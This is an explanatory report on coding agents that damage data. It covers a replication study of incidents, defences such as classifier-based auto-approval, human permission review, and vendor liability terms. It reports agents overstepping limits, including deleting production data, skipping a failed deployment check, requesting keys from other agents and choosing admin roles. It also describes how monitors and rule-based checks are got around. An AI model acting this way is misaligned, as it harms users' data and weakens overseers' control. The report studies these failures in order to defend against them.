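| Prompt injection and similar | 43 | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Malicious or altered tool | 13 | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |

GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in one of 549 control runs. The difference is almost 18 percentage points, so nearly all of the harm depended on the hazard.

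These percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday work. The researchers chose each hazard because it had appeared in a reported incident, so every run with the hazard put the agent in a situation where something had gone wrong before. An ordinary programming session may not include such a situation.

Replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, as Wang and colleagues stress, though the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a single point. But malicious tools, which also involve an attacker, caused more harm than any other type, because the agent installed them at the user's request and then followed their setup steps. Defences that look for hidden instructions would help little against accidents, but a company still needs to control which tools its agents install.

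The main runs used a simple harness that the researchers had written, so they also tested two commercial products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten replications of destructive actions. Both ran without approval prompts. Each product caused harm in three of 30 runs, and all the harmful runs came from one replication.

In that replication, the user asks the agent to reorganise documents stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. iCloud can keep a file online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. The agent copies the placeholders to a new folder and deletes the originals, so only empty files remain. Both products made this mistake every time.

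Neither product caused harm in the other nine replications. In the Replit version, both asked for permission because of the code freeze. Three runs per replication could easily miss a rarer failure, but the result suggests that the 18% to 33% range would overstate the risk of these products on destructive tasks. The researchers' own harness gave similar results for the same two models on those ten replications, so the lower rate is due more to the choice of tasks and models than to the commercial harnesses.

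### Where the 89% comes from

The paper's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications. A replication counts as reproduced if at least one run with the hazard caused harm. By that standard, the five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. Of those 57, 32 were supported, 23 were suggestive and two had no control.

No model caused harm in the remaining 51 replications. But a true rate of up to about 20% could still produce no harm in 15 runs, so the researchers investigated why each replication had failed and then tried again in two ways.

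Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, reproduced 23 of the 51 incidents without any change to the replication. In one of these, an agent had mistakenly sent about $441,000 in cryptocurrency, and only a small, older model repeated the mistake.

The researchers reproduced another 16 incidents in later rounds, making only changes that the incident reports supported. Three needed more steps because the harm came at the end of a long chain. Eight needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as a chat window that loads images automatically, which lets hidden instructions send data to an attacker. The researchers made the same changes to the controls. In five of these replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of its runs with the hazard and in none of 100 control runs.

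Adding the 39 later successes to the original 57 gives 96 of 108, or 89%. (The match with the 96 incidents is a coincidence.) This is the share of cases in which some model could be made to repeat the harm at least once in a version faithful to the report. The original 57, or 53%, is more useful to a customer who wants to know how many old mistakes the five newer models still make. Firm statistical evidence exists for 32 of the 108, or 30%, which are the supported replications.

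Twelve replications never reproduced the reported failure. They include versions of two deletions from real cloud systems, one at DataTalks.Club and one that the Financial Times attributed to Kiro. The researchers blame missing context, since reports usually include the harmful command but little of the session before it. The failure to reproduce the Kiro deletion therefore doesn't support Amazon's account over the newspaper's.

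### What greater capability changes

The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. (Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 others, and a setup error excluded 15.) Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63. It avoided harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had caused it, including the one with the iCloud placeholders.

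The improvement over the best of the five is uncertain, since the 95% interval for Sonnet 5.5 runs from 9% to 18%. The evidence on prompt injection is clearer. In twelve replications of published attacks on real products, the five main models caused harm in only two of 180 runs. When the researchers reran eight of these with the missing product details restored, five succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, and no more than four succeeded against any of the main models.

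More capable models still make many mistakes. All five models caused harm in the same 18 replications. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. The five models are fairly similar in age, and none was among the strongest on sale in November 2026, so differences between models would probably explain more of the variation in a wider range. But for a customer choosing among comparable models, removing a hazard should matter more than switching models.

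Vendors' own reports also show that progress is uneven. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it had full access and no sandbox. The model tried to point `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, but deleted the personal folder instead. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and promised extra safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI had found in simulated use that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, a category that includes deleting data in ways a user would not expect and would strongly object to.

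Anthropic's results are mixed too. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview in behavioural tests and reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

Such results may have two different causes. In ROGUE-AI, the agents usually failed to recognise the danger. The researchers checked 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the agent never named the hazard in its text before acting. In 64 of those runs, it had already read output that showed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero. A more capable model may learn to notice such signs. However, Anthropic says its analysis of Mythos 5's internal workings indicates that the model is aware that its destructive actions are transgressive. Better understanding would not stop a model from acting anyway.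 Preventing such actions calls for different training or limits on what the agent can access.

Rerunning the replications costs between $0.54 and $47 for each additional model, so a vendor could afford to check every release for mistakes that an earlier version had stopped making.

### Warnings, separation and confirmation

To find out what would have prevented the harm, the researchers took the replications each model had failed most often and changed one thing at a time. Because they picked the worst cases, the failure rate before any changes is very high.

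| Change | Runs that still caused harm, by model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note of the same length after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note stating the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| The user's rule repeated in the request | 67–80% |
| A safe method available | 67–100% |
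| A safe method named in the request | 17–60% |

Adding a neutral note had almost no effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. In the Replit version, the effective note said that running the tests would drop the production database. Repeating the rule against changes helped much less, which fits Lemkin's experience with warnings in capital letters. Such a rule doesn't help if the agent doesn't realise that its test command will change the database.

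Somebody has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it, and anyone who knew that the tests wiped live records could run the tests on another database instead. Warnings are more practical if a tool can generate them, for example by printing the name of the database and the number of rows a command will delete. Whether warnings work also depends on the model. In 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful runs, the latest output showed the hazard and the model acted anyway. Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same in 15 of its 49.

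Separating test data from live data is more dependable. The control in the Replit version separates the two, and no model wiped the live records in any control run, whatever it understood about the tests. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account the agent can't use. They group this measure with other checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits, and don't report a separate result for it. With these checks in place, the five models together caused harm in 26 of 730 runs (about 4%).

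The researchers then rewrote some scenarios to get around the same checks, and harm rose to 98 of 352 runs, or 28%. The checks that failed depended on the form of an action. For example, one blocked certain addresses on a website, but GPT-5.6-luna fetched the data as soon as it appeared at an unlisted address. Withholding a credential should be harder to get around, because changing the form of an action doesn't give the agent a password it lacks. That holds only if the agent can't reach another copy, as an agent could at PocketOS.

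A separate test shows the same weakness of written rules. It recreates the start of an incident from July 2026, in which agents in OpenAI's security evaluations found a shared message board and some of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the rebuilt version, half of the agents lacked a key they needed. When their configuration listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When it listed a read-only copy, none of the 70 agents posted anything. In another run, the prompt forbade messages to other agents, and 39 of the 50 without a key posted all the same. (That run also mentioned a score, so its higher rate is not directly comparable.)

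Asking the user for confirmation worked best in the experiment, with no harm in 135 runs. But GPT-5.6-luna finished only seven of 27 tasks when it had to ask, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share when they had to ask. The "user" was a program that checked every request and approved only what the task required, without tiring as a person might.

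## Who approves the agent's commands: the user or an automatic check

People review commands less reliably than the program that answered the confirmation requests in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic and Cursor have now made a second AI model the default reviewer. It probably catches more dangerous commands than a typical user does, but most of the evidence for this comes from the vendors.

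### Prompts, sandboxes, no checks and automatic checks

In the manual mode described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. The user can reject a bad command but has to stay at the computer. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) reports a small test of a similar setting in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The agent stopped for approval nine times in one run and 13 times in another.

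A sandbox reduces the need for approval prompts, but the user has to configure each new capability. It also can't stop an agent from misusing access that the task requires. For example, an agent that repairs a production database needs a connection to it, and it can use the same connection to delete data.

Users can also turn the prompts off. Anthropic advises doing this only in an isolated environment, where Claude Code can't damage the host computer. A few checks remain with the prompts off, such as the one for commands that the software recognises as deleting the user's whole home folder.

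In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, checks risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's launch post of March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Five months later, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

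### How auto mode handles a command

When an agent requests a command, such as one that deletes branches from a shared server, Claude Code first applies fixed rules. A deny rule written by the user blocks the command at once, and a narrow allow rule usually lets it run. Reading files and editing most files in the project folder need no review. Almost everything else goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including this command. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because they could persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In the March version, the classifier first made a quick decision to allow or block the command, leaning towards blocking. If it flagged the command, it then reasoned through the same material before making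 a final decision.

The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised this particular action, and a related goal isn't enough. For example, if a user writes "you can force-push" without naming the branch, the classifier still blocks the force push, which would overwrite the branch's history on the server.

When the automatic check blocks a command, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve commands.

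By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, database migrations and `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform a month before auto mode existed. A block might have saved the platform, but Grigorev had found the agent's argument for the command logical and could have approved it when asked. Another default rule blocks the agent from deleting a database or similar resource that it didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. The volume deletion at PocketOS was of this kind, although that agent ran in Cursor.

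Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until the user lifts the restriction. An instruction such as Lemkin's code freeze then doesn't depend only on the agent's own judgment. However, the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

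### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic designed auto mode partly around its log of incidents involving its staff's agents. Besides the deleted branches and the search for other tokens, the company describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and others that attempted migrations on a production database. In another case, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check.

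Anthropic has since described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- An engineer asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.
- During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

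These examples show that agents with skilled users can attempt very damaging actions during ordinary work. In the first two, the agent was plainly still trying to do what the user had asked. Anthropic picked the examples to promote the feature, so they aren't evidence of how often it works.

### What other tools do by default

| Tool | Default for a new user | Main alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
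| Claude Code | Automatic check | Manual prompts; no prompts |
| Cursor | Sandbox where possible, automatic check for other calls | List of pre-approved actions; no prompts |
| Codex | Sandbox, with a prompt when the agent needs to go outside it | Automatic check in place of those prompts; full access |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Manual prompts | Automatic check; no prompts |

Cursor has moved furthest from manual approval. Cursor's *Run Modes* says the company withdrew the "Ask Every Time" setting for new users on 22 May 2026 and introduced Auto-review as the recommended default a week later. Users can still get a prompt for every action by leaving the list of pre-approved actions empty. Auto-review's classifier can open files in the project, for instance to read a script before the agent runs it. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that the classifier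 blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on their own machines, never ask for approval.

OpenAI relies on the sandbox first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In OpenAI's documentation, the user was still the default reviewer as of May 2026. For its own staff, OpenAI requires a sandbox and restricts network access alongside the automatic check, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

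Copilot sessions in VS Code still start with manual approval prompts, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The user can switch to "Assisted permissions", in which a model reviews each tool call and the user decides on any that the model doesn't approve. The first time the user switches, a warning about possible mistakes appears.

### How people answer permission prompts

If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of judgment.

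Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. Most of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Auto mode adds a check for these users and suspends their broadest rules while it is on.

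User review fails partly because of how approval prompts are designed. Most of them show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

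Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time they had and the possible consequences. The researchers warn vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue. In the user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), showing reviewers the relevant evidence accounted for most of the fall in unsafe approvals.

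### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

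The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the automatic check would therefore have stopped only six more commands. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

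The gap is too large to dismiss, but the 13.6% probably understates what a careful developer would catch. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and a developer might recognise the name of a production database that a hired tester would not. Anthropic, which designed the study, also sells the product and benefits when customers let agents work for longer.

People do much better in some other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped. They had few prompts to read, each in plain language, and unwanted actions were common. The actions were milder than Anthropic's commands,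 and some participants may have been willing to let the assistant buy travel insurance.

In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. A good automatic check may therefore achieve little if users approve the actions it flags. Participants who wrote their own rules in advance did worst, mainly because they usually chose "ask" and then approved the action.

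Auto mode's advantage also depends on how much more freedom people give their agents. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. If users ran agents so much more under auto mode that dangerous attempts rose about eightfold, about as many would get through as before. Nothing suggests an increase of that size, but Anthropic does promote auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours.

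### Errors on real actions

The planted commands had nothing to do with the tester's task, which probably made them easier for the classifier to recognise. Anthropic's results from March 2026 include 52 harder cases, all real overeager actions from employees' sessions. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

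Auto mode wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions (0.4%). The quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, but it would have missed only 6.6% of overeager actions. Anthropic added the second stage to reduce interruptions and accepted that more of the dangerous actions would get through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a pull request without agreeing to have its history overwritten. Anthropic has changed both the classifier's model and its rules since March, so the current miss rate may be different. OpenAI's reviewer performed similarly on invented cases, refusing 90.3% of overeager actions.

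Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

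This comparison uses real work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better backups. Or they may have given their agents riskier tasks, in which case the figures would understate the benefit. The percentages also depend on which sessions the monitoring flags. For example, if 24 of 1,000 flagged auto mode sessions involved serious harm, the rate would be 2.4%. If the monitoring hadn't flagged 600 of the harmless sessions, the rate would be 6%, and the gap would almost disappear. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared or what share of all sessions the monitoring flagged in each mode.

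Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer let through 5.83%. But Anthropic's latest models let through only 0.09% even with no checks, so auto mode's result is mostly because of the models themselves. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier and found harm in 14.8% of risky tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval.

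When auto mode launched, Willison objected that any protection based on AI is non-deterministic, so nobody can be sure it will stop a given command. He prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on file access and network connections. Trębacz and colleagues likewise say OpenAI's reviewer does not guarantee security. Users can combine a sandbox with an automatic check in both Claude Code and Codex.

### Responsibility when the check lets a command through

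With manual prompts, a vendor can point out after an incident that the user approved the command. Anthropic's own study weakens that argument. If people stop only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, a click to approve a command is poor evidence that the user understood it. The vendor also decides how many prompts appear and what they show.

When auto mode lets a harmful command through, the user may never have seen it. Anthropic chose the classifier's model, the default rules and how to balance missing dangerous commands against interrupting the user. Under Jarmak's principle, Anthropic's share of the responsibility should therefore grow. Anthropic usually also supplies the model that requested the command, which makes it responsible for both the agent's mistake and the failed check.

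Cursor's classifier currently runs on a small Google model and may review commands from an agent that uses an Anthropic model. Cursor should be responsible for the check because it chose the classifier's model and wrote its instructions. The company that trained the agent's model remains responsible for the agent's tendency to overstep.

Deployers still decide what the agent can reach, whether separate backups exist and which commands need a deny rule. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and in its August announcement it recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A company that knows this and still lets an agent use production credentials unsupervised has accepted the risk. The responsible person may be a manager or administrator, since an organisation can choose the default mode for its developers.

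It is less clear that someone who never changed the settings has accepted that risk. The first time Claude Code starts a session in auto mode by default, it shows a notice with a link. To turn off all prompts, a user must first accept responsibility, in a dialog, for what the agent does without permission checks. That acceptance is better evidence of a deliberate choice than the notice is, whatever the contracts disclaim.

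It can be unclear whether a user agreed to the automatic check. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained about a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". With the box ticked, clicking "Run" to approve a single command also switched the user's general setting to Auto-review. Cursor conceded that this didn't make consent clear enough, but said risky commands would still face other checks. If an agent then caused damage, Cursor could hardly argue that the user had knowingly given up manual approval.

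Investigators would also need to know which mode was on, whether the classifier reviewed the command and what information the classifier received. The permission settings at PocketOS are still unknown. Anthropic now runs many of these checks on its own servers, so it may have records that the customer lacks.

Anthropic found that people catch few dangerous commands, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes personally. Its engineers distinguish careful review from habitual clicking, and acknowledge that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who really checks every command. A team can write an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, so that the classifier handles routine work and a person decides on actions such as production migrations. Fewer prompts may not be enough, since the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands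 even early in a session. The reviewer also needs to know which database the command will change, what it will delete and whether a recent backup exists.

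## What the contracts say when an agent does damage

A customer who loses data to a coding agent will probably bear most of the cost. Vendors' standard terms typically limit what the vendor pays to a few months' or a year's fees, exclude many of the likely losses, and make the customer responsible for supervising the agent. Cursor and Replit promise business customers, but not individuals, that the tool will work as its documentation describes.

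### Cursor's and Replit's terms

SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, after Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database. The product is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but customers still sign with Anysphere, Cursor's original maker. Companies sign its *Master Services Agreement*, which is undated but names SpaceXAI among the affiliates it protects. Individuals accept its *Terms of Service*, last revised in early September according to *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

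Replit also has separate terms for businesses and consumers. Its Commercial Agreement is dated 26 February (Replit, 2026). The "shared responsibility model" page in Replit's documentation sets out who does what.

In the table, an indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the customer.

| | Cursor, business | Cursor, individual | Replit, business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
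| Warranty | Works substantially as documented | None ("as is") | Works materially as documented |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous six months, or $100 if that is more | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Excluded losses | Lost data, revenue and profit; indirect losses | Lost profit, goodwill and other "intangible loss"; indirect losses | Lost profit, loss of use, business interruption; indirect losses |
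| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | None | Intellectual property claims |
| Who reviews the output | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Who keeps backups | Customer | Customer | Replit, for published code and the databases it manages |

Replit's consumer terms of August 2026 disclaim all warranties as far as the law allows, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Service provided AS IS without warranties*. ConductAtlas' *Replit Terms of Service* reports that standard use must be personal and non-commercial, so someone who builds a business app under those terms may be breaking them.

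The wording on lost data matters most for the incidents described so far. Anysphere's business agreement excludes liability for lost data, "whether direct or indirect", which covers the deletion itself as well as its consequences. Replit's agreement doesn't mention lost data, so a business customer could argue that the cost of recreating a deleted table is a direct loss Replit should pay for, up to the cap.

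The indemnities cover copyright and patent claims, so they would do little after a deletion. They would not have helped PocketOS if a car-rental firm had sued it over lost bookings. Replit's agreement also requires a business customer to defend Replit against any outside claim that the customer's use of the platform "harms a third party", and to pay any resulting judgment. The cap in that agreement limits only Replit's liability. On a plain reading, if Replit's agent wiped records belonging to a customer's client and the client sued Replit, the customer would have to pay without a cap.

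Under both of Cursor's agreements, a customer who enables a feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation" accepts all the risks, including data loss. This is clear enough for someone who turned off every prompt, but less clear for someone using Cursor's default, Auto-review, which replaces most confirmations with an automatic check. A new user who keeps the default has arguably not enabled anything, and the argument is stronger for a user who missed the pre-ticked "Enable Auto-review" box.

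### An illustrative claim

Suppose a company has paid Cursor $200 a month for more than a year when the agent deletes the company's live database. The company loses $90,000 in sales and spends $60,000 on staff time to rebuild the data. All three figures are invented.

The agreement excludes the lost sales outright. Anysphere would argue that the $60,000 is a loss of data and excluded too. Even if the customer defeated that argument, it could recover at most $2,400 (12 × $200), or 1.6% of its loss. A customer that had subscribed only three months earlier could recover at most $600. Under the individual terms, the limit for a long-standing customer paying the same price would be $1,200.

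The business cap has exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Gross negligence is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake, and generally requires something close to knowingly ignoring a serious danger. Anysphere also excludes liability for lost data and profits in a separate clause that doesn't include these exceptions, so a customer who proved gross negligence might still recover little unless the law overrode that clause.

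Few customers would sue for $2,400 in any case. Since August 2026, Cursor's individual terms have required disputes to go to court in one of two Texas counties instead of to arbitration, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026). The business agreement names the same counties. Both agreements also bar class actions, so customers with small claims can't share the cost of a lawyer.

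The time limits for claims are also short, at one year under federal law and two years under state law. They run from the event, not from the day the customer discovers the damage. This matters little when an agent deletes a database, because people notice quickly. But if an agent introduces a fault that miscalculates invoices for 25 months before anyone notices, the right to sue may have expired.

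### The customer, the tool vendor and the model provider

A customer in PocketOS's position has separate contracts with the tool vendor and the hosting company. It normally has no contract with the model provider for that use, because the tool vendor buys access to the model and resells it as part of the product.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) describes a custom contract to supply models to Cursor, which OpenAI could cancel after a change of ownership. In August, OpenAI announced that it would cancel because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Developers who relied on those models had no contract under which to object. The original cutoff of 12 November has since moved, and no new date has been announced, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

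Anysphere's business agreement disclaims all warranties on behalf of its "Key Technology Providers", which include the suppliers of AI models and cloud hosting. But the liability cap covers only Anysphere, its affiliates and the customer, and another clause denies rights under the agreement to all outsiders except Anysphere's affiliates. If a Cursor customer sued Anthropic, Anthropic might therefore be unable to rely on either the disclaimer or the cap.

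That would be a limited advantage. Without a contract, the customer would have to sue for negligence or under product liability law, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The customer would also have to show that the model was at fault, which is difficult when the tool vendor holds the system prompt and much of the session record.

The tool vendor could try to pass a loss on to the model provider. Custom contracts such as OpenAI's with Cursor are private, but the standard business terms suggest the likely obstacles. ConductAtlas summarises Anthropic's terms as capping liability at 12 months' fees and excluding lost profits and lost data, with indemnities outside the cap. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* says those indemnities cover intellectual property. A large tool vendor pays Anthropic far more than $200 a month, so its cap would be much higher,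 but the exclusion of lost data would still block most of a claim like PocketOS's.

OpenAI's standard terms also exclude indirect and consequential damages for both sides, according to ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend its indemnity for Enterprise customers to third-party claims over their use of the model's output, but this does not cover the loss of the customer's own files.

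### When the customer brings its own key

Some tools let customers enter their own API key, in which case the customer has a contract with the model provider and is billed by it directly. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are an agreement between Anthropic and the customer that governs the customer's use of Anthropic API keys.

This gives the customer a second company to claim against, under a separate cap. If the company in the example paid Cursor $200 a month and Anthropic $150, the caps would be $2,400 and $1,800. To collect both, the customer would have to show that Cursor and Anthropic had each broken their own contract. The customer also becomes bound by Anthropic's exclusion of liability for lost data, which may not have applied before.

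When one company supplies the model and another supplies the harness, each can more easily blame the other. Anthropic could argue that Cursor's harness gave the model a misleading prompt, while Anysphere, which makes Cursor, could argue that the model ignored a clear one. Anysphere also gives no warranty for optional third-party services, and could argue that these include a model the customer connected with their own API key. Customers who want one company to be responsible for the whole agent may be better off buying the model and harness from the same company.

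Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to use through the API or the Team and Enterprise plans. Two developers at the same company could therefore run identical commands with different rights if only one of them uses a personal subscription.

### Safety features that fail

Vendors advertise a product's safety features while disclaiming responsibility for damage it causes. Anysphere warrants to Cursor's business customers that the service will perform substantially as documented, so they may have a claim if a documented feature, such as the "Destructive Guardrails" that Crane cited, fails. Anysphere defines documentation as its manuals, guides and technical documentation, so a promise in a user guide counts, but one made only in an advertisement probably doesn't.

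A customer would still have to show that the guardrail was switched on and that the documentation covered the command the agent ran. The public record of the PocketOS deletion doesn't establish either point. An individual user has no such warranty, even if they subscribed because of the same guide.

The documentation warranty could also help Replit's business customers. Replit accepts responsibility in its documentation for backing up the databases it manages. If a backup did not exist, the customer could argue that the platform had not performed as documented. This promise is more useful than a general assurance of safety because it is easy to check whether Replit kept it. The 12-month cap would still apply to any payment.

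To recover more than the cap, a customer would usually need a claim that doesn't rest on the contract's promises, such as fraud or deceptive advertising. Courts distinguish vague praise from specific statements of fact. Replit calling itself "the safest place for vibe coding" is probably too vague to support a claim. A statement that a feature blocks destructive commands is specific enough to be true or false, and a customer can reasonably rely on it.

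Anysphere's business agreement says it replaces all earlier "representations", which would include sales statements, but this may not protect the company from a fraud claim. In *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that such a standard clause doesn't bar a fraud claim unless the customer has clearly given up the right to rely on the other side's statements. The customer must still prove that the vendor knew its statement was false or made it recklessly. An ordinary bug in a guardrail wouldn't meet that test, but continuing to advertise the guardrail after learning that it didn't work might.

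The US Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company for deceptive advertising, whatever its customers agreed to, although such a case doesn't necessarily compensate them.

### Whether the division is fair

The vendors' best argument is that only the customer controls what the agent can reach and whether the data is backed up elsewhere. Anysphere can't see how many copies of a database a customer keeps at Railway, or what the records are worth. One customer paying $200 a month might have $500 at stake and another $5 million. If Anysphere were liable for both losses in full, it would have to raise prices for everyone or keep the agent off valuable systems. A cheap daily backup would often let the second customer restore its data.

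Customers can reply that they can't inspect the parts of the agent that fail. They don't see the model's training or all of the harness, and Anysphere can change its service at its own discretion, though for business customers a change must not materially harm the service. Its terms also forbid customers to reverse-engineer, "probe" or scan the product. Under the business agreement, a customer who breaks these restrictions loses the cap on its liability, while Anysphere's liability for an ordinary failure of its own stays capped. A company that tested the guardrails too aggressively might therefore face a larger claim than Anysphere could face if the guardrails failed.

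The customer's duty to review the agent's work is also harder to meet than it sounds. Replit tells customers to treat each approval as "a real review, not a click-through". Vendors can fairly expect a company to review a major database change, but a contract that relies on careful approval of every command gives the customer a task that Anthropic's hired testers did badly.

The vendors have the stronger case on backups held with another company, but the customers have the stronger case on documented safety features. Replit's division of duties comes closer to Jarmak's principle, because Replit looks after the backups of databases it hosts. Cursor doesn't host the customer's production database, so it makes sense for the customer to back it up. A vendor also has a reason to cap its liability for losses from a database it doesn't know, but that reason doesn't justify giving individual users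 no promise that a guardrail will work as described.

### Insurance

Insurance could cover the gap between a $2,400 cap and a $150,000 loss, but an ordinary business liability policy probably won't. In the US, these policies mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their physical property, and the standard form doesn't count electronic data as physical property. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to exclude claims arising from generative AI by adding optional wording from Verisk, which writes standard policy forms.

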